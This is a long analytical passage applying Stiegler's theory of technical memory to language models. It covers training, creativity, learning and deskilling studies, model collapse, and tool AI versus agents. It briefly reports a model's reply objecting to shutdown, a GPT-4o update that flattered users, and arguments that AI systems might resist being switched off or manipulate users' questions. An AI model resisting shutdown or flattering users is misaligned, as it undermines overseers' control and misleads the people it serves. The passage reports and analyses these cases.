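OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after Stiegler's death, so others have had to work out what his theory implies about it. A large language model fits his definition of a tertiary retention, because it holds memory in a material support outside any living mind. The support is a file of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. The way developers produced the file determines what the parameters preserve and whose memory it is.

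### What each stage of training keeps

Developers start with a corpus, a very large collection of text. Longo's *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations* gives figures of 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 13 trillion for GPT-4 a year later. The model estimates the probability of each token from the ones before it. If the next word in a sentence is "rent" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits, which is Shannon's measure of surprise. At a probability of 0.8, the penalty would be about 0.3 bits. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "rent" more likely.

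After trillions of such adjustments, the parameters retain patterns of wording, many of the facts and arguments people expressed, and some passages verbatim. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got an early model, GPT-2, to reproduce strangers' names and phone numbers. Training mostly discards who wrote something, when, and in reply to whom. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (Shalizi, 2025) describes a less obvious loss. A model can respond to a sentence nobody has written before only by treating it as similar to others, so training also determines which differences the model ignores.

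The training text came from millions of people, few of whom agreed to this use, and Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, notes that some of it was pirated novels. Researchers with access to a model and its training text can partly trace an answer to its sources. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did so in 2023 for a reply in which a model objected to being shut down. One of the most influential passages was from a work of science fiction, which Shalizi identifies as Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

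Next, people rate the model's answers. Developers train a second program to predict the ratings and use it to steer the model towards answers that people prefer. This stage retains the raters' tastes, as shaped by the company's instructions, but discards their reasons and most of their disagreements, much as Tournesol's single score does. It can also produce odd results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

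Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the steps of the successful ones more likely. The parameters retain procedures that worked, including some that no person wrote down. This is harder to fit into Stiegler's theory, in which a flint preserves the gestures of the person who shaped it, because the parameters preserve traces of attempts that no person made. Hansen's sensors similarly record heartbeats that nobody feels. People still supply the problems and the checking program, and the company owns the result. This stage of training retains no trace of anything the program cannot check, such as whether a proof would help a student understand.

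### How a model differs from a library and a recording

A library reader can compare two books that disagree and see who wrote each one. A language model composes answers without keeping separate documents that a user could compare in this way. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, so users can see some of the sources. But the links cover only what the chatbot retrieved for that answer, not the texts that shaped its parameters.

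Shalizi compares language models to library card catalogues, since both put people in touch with other people's work. He thinks worrying that models will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as worrying that catalogues will. The comparison is good on access but misses a difference that matters to organology, which is that people who use a chatbot usually don't need to go on to the book, as they would with a catalogue.

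In *The Fourth Memory*, Chatonsky and Citton (2026) argue that AI has added a fourth kind of memory to Stiegler's three. They use the case of a song that a producer in Nancy released in August 2023 in the cloned voice of the Belgian singer Angèle, who had never sung it. In this fourth memory, old recordings survive only as clusters of patterns, from which software generates things that resemble them. The song preserves how Angèle sounds but not any performance. A fourth kind may not be necessary, because Stiegler defined the third, tertiary retention, by the medium that holds the memory and not by its accuracy. But he usually argued from discs and films of real events, and listeners can no longer assume that a recording captures one.

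The owner can also alter a model after people have come to rely on it, whereas a publisher cannot change copies of a book that readers already own. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. Models with downloadable parameters are an exception, since a library or a charity can keep its own copy unchanged.

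Stiegler's experiment with the record doesn't work on a chatbot either, because it relies on the record staying the same, and someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice will probably get two different answers.

### Alombert and Ross on the automation of expression

Ross makes this difference central to his lecture on ChatGPT. The chatbot gives two different answers because its makers built in an element of chance, while the listener hears differently the second time because her memory has changed. Stiegler called memory like hers, which people rewrite whenever they read it, an "idiotext". Ross concludes that computational loops have very little, perhaps nothing, to do with this kind of memory.

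His contrast has a technical counterpart, in that a chatbot normally reads its parameters during a conversation without changing them. It does take account of what the user has already typed, and many chatbots now save notes between sessions, so the gap is narrower than in 2023. Ross's deeper claim is that human memory is open to surprise because people want things, and their aims can change as they interpret what they encounter. Better answers from a chatbot would not refute this claim, because it is about what a memory is for.

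Alombert is more concerned with the user, who hands the work of expression to the model. When a housing adviser writes to a landlord, she recalls the damp flat she visited and imagines how he will read her description. People have different styles because they draw on different experiences. An adviser who asks a model for a finished letter can skip both steps, though she may still recall and imagine if she supplies the details and rewrites the draft.

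Alombert does not blame the algorithms themselves. In *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a three-way conversation, she says that asking whether an algorithm is intelligent or stupid is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She also describes a tool she helped to develop, which transcribes videos automatically and takes a researcher to the moment when someone says a given word. The researcher still has to watch and interpret the videos, whereas a chatbot that summarised them could leave the researcher with little to do.

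Her argument about culture starts from the idea that a text prediction, unlike a weather forecast, can bring about what it predicts, as when a phone suggests the next word and the user accepts it. If millions of people accept likely words, their writing becomes more alike, and some of it then becomes training data for the next model. She cites a 2024 study in *Nature* in which models deteriorated when researchers trained them on the output of earlier models.

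In that study, generated text largely replaced human text from one round to the next. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that adding generated text to the original text, instead of replacing it, avoided the collapse. The danger therefore depends on whether people keep writing things worth adding. This is a reason to take seriously Alombert and the economist Gaël Giraud's proposal that AI companies should pay into a common fund for new work and contributory platforms.

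The French discussion is wider than Alombert's position. Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2025) collected twenty contributions in *Penser l’intelligence artificielle*, on subjects from the history of cybernetics to translation. The contributors disagree about how worried to be. Chatonsky and Citton, who wrote one of the chapters, enjoy the game that Angèle and her audience were playing and are impatient with people who want to regain their autonomy from machines.

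### Storing the way someone reasons

A general language model blends its sources until few readers could identify any of them. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) instead tried to capture how two particular scholars in the humanities and social sciences reason. They used only published work, about 1,742 pages for one scholar and 35 papers, chapters and longer works for the other. From this work they extracted how each scholar defines a subject, what evidence each accepts and which arguments each refuses. They gave what they had extracted to a language model as instructions, without retraining it, and had it review papers, supervise doctoral students, lecture and debate.

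Three senior academics judged the work. They found it up to standard in every report on reviewing and supervision, and in all six overall assessments they placed the imitations at or above senior lecturer level in Australia. They also noticed that one imitation was better at policing the use of concepts and the other at designing research, matching descriptions of the real scholars. When Deng and Liu reversed the speaking order in a debate, each imitation kept its line of argument.

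This suggests that something specific to each scholar came through, but it does not show how much that contributed. Deng and Liu report that ordinary chatbots did not reach the standard across all the tasks, but this was their own judgement, and they did not publish the comparison in the same detail. A blind test of the same model with and without the instructions would provide stronger evidence.

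Deng and Liu call the stored reasoning "a new species of tertiary retention", because it preserves how a scholar thinks rather than what the scholar said. This is new for scholarship, but it departs less from Stiegler's theory than they suggest. In that theory, factory machines already stored workers' gestures, and Deng and Liu describe the same process reaching people who must publish their methods to keep their jobs. These scholars have not lost any knowledge, but students might not learn to review and supervise, which they would otherwise have learned by doing it.

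### Cultural technology and mechanized tradition

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, the US-based researchers Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of language models by drawing on political science, psychology, statistics and sociology. They compare models with writing and print, which let people learn from strangers, and with markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information on a large scale. A price summarises information about who has and wants a product, but leaves most of the detail out. A language model similarly summarises a culture's texts. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

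This is close to an organological description and easier to connect with existing research on prices, censuses and elections. It also raises the question of ownership. Writers and publishers have always needed each other and disagreed over money, and Farrell and colleagues expect the dispute to get worse when a few companies control systems that process almost everything at once.

Farrell and colleagues think that individual people first perceive, invent and set goals, and that cultural technologies then spread the results, whereas Stiegler thought that people acquired these powers by living with tools. Farrell and colleagues also insist that large models are not agents, and *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) calls it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. That view is a better fit for a model trained only to predict text than for one that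 has also learned to complete tasks.

In Shalizi's own version, generative AI is mechanized tradition. He argues that models write in formulas, but so do people, usually for good reasons. Singers of oral epics relied on stock phrases to compose as they performed. Scientific papers follow a fixed order so that readers can quickly find which chemicals the researchers used. These formulas belong to traditions, and a language model has learned nearly all of them. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which dies with its owner, and intellect, the stock of forms that a community hands down. A model offers its users intellect in this sense.

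People ordinarily learn formulas by reading many examples and trying to write their own. Shalizi says the point of those attempts was more to "internalize the forms" than to have the finished pieces. The organological worry about the doctor's note and the adviser's letter is also that people lose this practice when a model writes for them. Unlike Alombert, Shalizi treats standard forms as mostly useful. He has a point, since a landlord's solicitor who reads fifty letters a week is probably glad that they all put the address and the complaint in the same place.

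### Whether probable text can be new

Alombert's strongest claim is that language models compute the most probable sequence of signs and so eliminate novelty. This claim conflates the probabilities a model has learned, the text it generates, and the text people have already written.

Models do not always choose the most probable token. Suppose the candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Longo describes two common ways of choosing among them. Top-k sampling picks at random among the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 keeps the first two. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three. Both methods discard the least probable token, which gives Alombert some support. But a passage of 100 tokens, each chosen with a probability of one half, has a total probability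 of about one in 10³⁰, so almost every long answer is a text that nobody has written before.

Longo replies that this kind of novelty is trivial, since every hurricane has a new shape and nobody calls hurricanes creative. He contrasts them with a jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard and risks losing her audience. He is right that chance alone explains very little, but training on tasks with checkable answers also selects among the results.

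When developers reward success while keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour, ideal training would multiply each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescale the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and a smaller β lets training move the model further. For example, a model might try the textbook method on a problem 90% of the time, a variant 9% and an odd idea 1%, when only the odd idea works. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and β = 0.2, the odd idea's weight rises from 0.01 to about 1.48, while the others stay at 0.90 and 0.09. The model will now choose the odd idea about 60% of the time. It still produces probable text, but an answer's probability now depends partly on whether it succeeds.

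Reinforcement learning cannot reward an idea that the model never tries. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, models without this training could solve at least as many problems as models with it. In those experiments, reinforcement learning made rare successes common and somewhat narrowed the range of approaches. A model can still reach something new by combining familiar steps in an order nobody has tried.

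Mathematics is a good place to look for such results, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on its style. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On an ordinary square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. If the grid shrinks until points 5 units apart are 1 unit apart, each point far enough from the edge has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs than a well-chosen grid. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

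The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that if a transformation of space defined by polynomials stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial transformation can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking the counterexample takes little more than calculating the factor and finding two points that the transformation sends to the same place. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

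A system that could only return the average of past writing would have repeated both conjectures, so the claim that language models eliminate novelty is false. Longo's more specific claim that they cannot produce proofs by contradiction is also false. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants routinely use such proofs.

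Longo could answer that people had posed both of these problems, and that real invention means a new way of seeing, such as perspective in painting or curved space in physics. But most human mathematicians also work on problems that someone else posed, and people still count their results as new. If the objection is that people should decide which problems matter, it is about authority, like the collective's argument about equal rights, and mathematical results cannot settle it.

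Another part of Alombert's argument holds, because a model that can write something new may still make a population's writing more alike. In mathematics, a checker rewards a strange method if it works. Letters and opinions have no such checker, and training on ratings favours what most raters like. Two hundred advisers could each send a letter that nobody had written before, yet all make the same argument in the same tone.

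Farrell and colleagues leave open whether models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. Models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones, which favours uniformity. But developers could build many models with different outlooks and have them debate one another. To find out which effect models have, researchers have to compare what many people produce with and without one, and measure wording separately from substance. What people produce without a model may already be uniform, for example if a busy housing charity was sending out a template.

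## Experiments on skill and shared knowledge, 2023 to 2026

Organology predicts that people who hand an activity to AI will lose the ability to do it, or never acquire it, unless a school, employer or profession makes sure they practise. To test this, researchers have to take the AI away and see what people can do alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the interface a researcher assigns from the thinking a person does while using it. A student given a chatbot can ignore its hints, or solve a problem before looking at its answer. In most experiments, researchers assign the interface but can only observe the thinking.

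### Answers and hints in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then pupils practised problems and took an exam on similar ones without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and the rest with a tutoring chatbot. The tutoring chatbot used the same model, but it also had the teachers' solutions and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

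Pupils with only books scored 28% on average in practice and 32% in the exam. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 14 points but lowered exam scores by 5 points, a relative fall of 17%. The tutoring chatbot raised practice scores by 36 points and left exam scores almost unchanged. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

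The working-paper version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* examines whether the plain chatbot had simply misled pupils. The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its reasoning errors had no clear effect on how pupils later did on matching exam problems. The paper therefore attributes the harm mainly to pupils' habit of asking for answers. This result counts slightly against the prediction that faultless drafts teach less, because pupils did not learn noticeably more where the chatbot was often wrong. However, it is not a fair test of that prediction, because nobody had asked pupils to look for mistakes.

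The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial doesn't show what pupils would remember a month later. It also can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' solutions, because the tutoring chatbot had both.

### Opposite results for programmers and undergraduates

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn a Python library that none of them had used. Those who learned with an AI assistant did not finish the exercises significantly faster than the others, and they averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI, compared with 67% for the others. According to InfoQ (2026), programmers who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who let it write the code scored below 40%.

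Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI. On a short test without it, these students scored 6.7 points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The AI group had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

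The tests may explain part of the difference. The programmers had to read and debug code, which people learn largely by writing it, whereas the undergraduates answered five multiple-choice questions, for which reading was good preparation. In both experiments, people who asked the AI for explanations tended to keep more of what they gained than people who had it produce the work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener or more able.

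Other trials that Fan reviews suggest AI helps most when the learner still does the task. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. Barcaui, by contrast, gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they studied, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

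People can also do worse without having lost any skill. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that those who had used an AI assistant did worse when they later had to work without it, especially if they had asked it for solutions. Cramer (2026) reported the research under the headline *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*. People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so a more likely explanation is that they became less willing to persist.

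*PAUSE* (2026) describes the largest body of evidence, an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years on an online tutoring platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Fan notes that their unsupervised results improved, as one would expect if many students were using AI to answer. However, the analysis is observational, and other things also changed in those years.

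### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

The strongest claim that AI erodes a skill people already have comes from a study at four Polish clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software.

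Lost practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still did most of their previous number of unaided examinations. They may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. They may also have been overworked, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the clinics introduced it. Such software usually raises detection, so something else had probably changed too.

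*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. For the less experienced doctors, the figure was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

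The two studies counted different growths, but the difference in timing may matter more. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors' attention changed rather than their skill. Hospitals would still have reason to worry about days when their software fails, but the Polish result would not be evidence of proletarianization.

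### The MIT essay study

The study that attracted the most public attention is weaker evidence than either of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble quoting their own essays. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their connectivity was still reduced, and the team called this effect "cognitive debt".

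Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on the study, calculate that a reliable comparison would have needed about 159 participants. They also point out that a "significant connection" meant one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections doesn't measure how hard a brain was working. The original paper also reports one result from the last session in opposite directions in two places. Its clearest finding is about how well people could quote their own essays, and an ordinary account of memory predicts that people will remember sentences they composed better than sentences they accepted. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, so outside help did not in itself impair memory.

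### Better stories that resemble one another

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and let some of them request ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those without, and the least creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another, so each writer had a reason to accept help that made the collection as a whole less varied.

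How developers train a model seems to affect whether it makes people's writing more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had 38 people write argumentative essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained on people's ratings. The essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before, so the similarity came from the model's text. This fits the suspicion that training on ratings favours what most raters like.

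The problem has not obviously gone away with newer models. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. A writer who switches to another company's chatbot for a different suggestion may therefore get much the same one.

Other results show that using AI doesn't always make people's work more alike. Contractor and Reyes found that essays students wrote with AI were no more alike than those written without it. In a 2024 experiment with more than 800 people, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed participants ideas from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with ideas from ChatGPT, before asking for their own. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but no better. This experiment added AI ideas to a pool of human ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers each consulted the model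 separately.

Organology also implies that the effect will persist after people stop using the tool. Qinghan Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 61 Chinese students. After five days of creative tasks, the students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity as soon as they had to work without it, but their ideas remained more alike, even 30 days later. Stiegler would have expected this result, since he thought recordings shaped what listeners went on to notice. The study needs repeating because its sample was small.

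### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Programmers can read the answers to questions that others have asked on Stack Overflow, but a question to a chatbot leaves no public record. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Good posts declined along with bad ones, so ChatGPT was replacing more than trivial questions.

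The site was already getting fewer questions before ChatGPT, and some users had long complained about its strict moderators. By December 2025 it received about 4,000 new questions a month, down from about 200,000 at its peak in 2014. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found no similar early decline in programmers' communities on Reddit. They suggest that people stayed because they valued one another's company as well as the answers.

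Wikipedia has lost readers more slowly. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and partly blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own content. Neal Reeves and colleagues had earlier compared twelve language editions and found no fall in edits or in the number of editors after ChatGPT's release. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer new editors, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

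A team can also lose its shared understanding of its software. Storey calls this erosion "cognitive debt", according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). The team's members might all still program well but be unable to explain why the system works as it does.

### When models learn from generated text

Models depend on this shared stock because developers train them on it. In the 2024 *Nature* study that Alombert cites, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material disappears first because a limited sample of generated text often leaves it out, so the next model isn't trained on it. The damage was much smaller when the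 team kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out why keeping the original text helps, using a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy data. If the first model's error is E and each round's generated data replaces the previous data, every round adds another E, so the error after n rounds is n × E. If developers keep all the earlier data, each new batch is a smaller share of the data and adds less error. The total is then E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds about 1.64 × E. After ten rounds, the error is 10E with replacement and about 1.55E with accumulation.

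Selection also helps, as Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in 2024. Generated text can be good training material if a checker removes the mistakes, which developers can arrange for mathematics and code. Models therefore need not decay as the web fills with their output. But Gerstgrasser's calculation assumes that the facts stay the same. Old forum posts cannot explain a programming library that came out last month. Models can read its manual and run tests, but they will miss whatever only its users discover if those users no longer write it down in public.

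### What separates harm from gain

Design explains part of the pattern, since the damage largely disappeared when researchers in the Turkish trial changed the chatbot. But withholding answers is not always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect. Many novices didn't know what to do with the prompts. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from a structured learning environment than from a plain assistant. The structured environment's advantage over a chatbot acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance.

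Institutions can also change how people use the same system. In a university field experiment, encouraging students to use a course chatbot increased its use but did not improve their midterm results. Guidance on how to learn with it then raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment is the most direct support for the claim that institutions matter, but it covers one course, not the years it takes to train a professional.

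Still, psychologists could have predicted nearly all the results on skill without organology. They have long known that retrieving an idea, checking it and correcting mistakes makes practice feel harder and learning last longer. A chatbot that does these things for students removes the practice. Guidance works because students who get hints still do much of it themselves. Hila (2024) reaches the worry about shared knowledge from the theory of justification alone, arguing in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people who can rely on correct answers have less reason to understand them.

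Organology directs attention to causes that an experiment on individuals can miss. In the Turkish school, marks for the practice problems counted towards pupils' final grades. The school therefore rewarded right answers at the stage when pupils needed to make mistakes, and copying from the chatbot was a sensible response. Bastani and colleagues gave every class the same grading rule, so they could not tell whether the plain chatbot would have done less harm without it. A trial that varied both the chatbot and the grading would test Stiegler's claim much better than another comparison of chatbots.

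An account of individual practice also explains little about Stack Overflow. A programmer may learn as much from a chatbot's explanation as from a stranger's, but the next programmer cannot read the chatbot's. Economists would call this a familiar public goods problem, in which people stop contributing to something they all use. Organology adds the expectation that communities with different rules and habits will respond differently to the same chatbot. The contrast between Stack Overflow and Reddit fits that expectation, but the two sites differed in too many other ways to show which rule or habit was responsible.

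## Tool AI, AI services and AI as normal technology compared, 2012 to 2026

Like Stiegler's followers, some writers in the English-language debate about AI risk don't picture advanced AI as one machine pursuing a goal of its own. Since 2012 they have proposed at least four alternatives, and they say more than Stiegler did about how to build AI systems or control their use.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

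Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, which wanted to work out a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligent agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) imagined that a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked the institute's theory and found no fault. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the agent on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He thought programmers could build something safer than an agent.

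Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought such a tool differed from an agent in one step of the program. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A, its likely effects and the other actions that scored well. The tool isn't programmed to make P large, so it has no reason to trick the user. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, and Karnofsky expected this to remain true of very capable systems.

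Karnofsky had heard the objection that a tool AI would need to gather data, which is itself an action. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend what to collect next. Others told him that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop them.

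In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described writing programs that answer a question and then, once they proved reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Another commenter pointed out that the main benefit of a very capable tool would be large, complicated plans, which people might follow without understanding them. Stiegler had the same worry about ordinary drivers who follow satellite navigation. He used them as an example of lost knowledge, while Karnofsky used a very similar tool as an example of a safe machine.

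In the best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools will be less valuable than agents because a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive. Gwern expects them to be less intelligent too. Deciding what to look up, which calculation to run and when to stop are all actions, so a system that learns to take them well should give better answers than one that cannot. Gwern also doubts that answering questions is harmless. A system rewarded for correct answers might steer users towards easy questions, or prefer changes that make the world easier to predict.

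Gwern was right that the market would favor agents. ChatGPT began as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it produced text that people could use or ignore, but by 2026 AI companies were selling agents that run code and use websites. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies build agents because users want them, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Karnofsky still deserves some credit, because for several years language models could discuss almost any subject without pursuing a goal from one conversation to the next, which many of his critics had not expected.

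### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that researchers were wrong to picture AI as a rational agent with a utility function, an idea he traced to an idealised model of human decision makers. He suggested looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is mostly to perform tasks for someone. He called this alternative "comprehensive AI services".

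LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, because it translates a contract and then stops. AI research could itself become a set of services, with one proposing designs, another running experiments and a third checking the results. AI could then speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler treated agents as one kind of product among many.

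Safety would come largely from the limits on each service. According to the argument that goals make AI risky, a system resists being switched off because it has more to do. That reason would not apply to a translator that has finished its contract. People could also use one service to check another.

The usual objection is that services combine into agents. Suppose a housing charity has four services, which read tenants' emails, find the relevant law, draft letters and send them. Each stops when its task is done. Then someone writes a short program that restarts all four whenever a reply arrives, keeps notes on every case and has a standing instruction to prevent evictions. The combination now pursues an open-ended goal, although none of its parts does. Developers build many of the agents of 2026 roughly this way. Each call to a language model returns a limited amount of text, and a loop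 feeds the result back into the model to produce the next step.

Drexler did not claim that nobody would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as assuming that concerns about agents are important. It also points out that anyone who can build a well-behaved general system could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. In practice, a few companies train general models, and thousands of products run on them. This matters for safety because two services built on the same model may share blind spots, which makes one a poor check on the other. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs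 + 4 years*, Drexler applied his framework to language models and continued to treat general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on how fast people adopt AI systems than on how the systems are designed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish the invention of methods, the development of products, and the slower process in which organisations change to use them. They expect this last stage to take decades.

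Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety failures, and the regulations that follow them, slow down the use of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm. For example, the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which predicts sepsis well only because the doctor already suspects it.

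Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that organisations have to reorganise. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was. The gains came when they laid out factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Stiegler, following Gille, similarly argued that technology changes faster than institutions, but he saw the delay as a source of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as time in which people can adapt and write rules. Both can be right, because a generation of trainees may learn without rules during the decades their profession takes to work them out.

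Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control through law, liability and ordinary management, even if AI systems can take actions. They think supervising AI will make up a growing share of most jobs.

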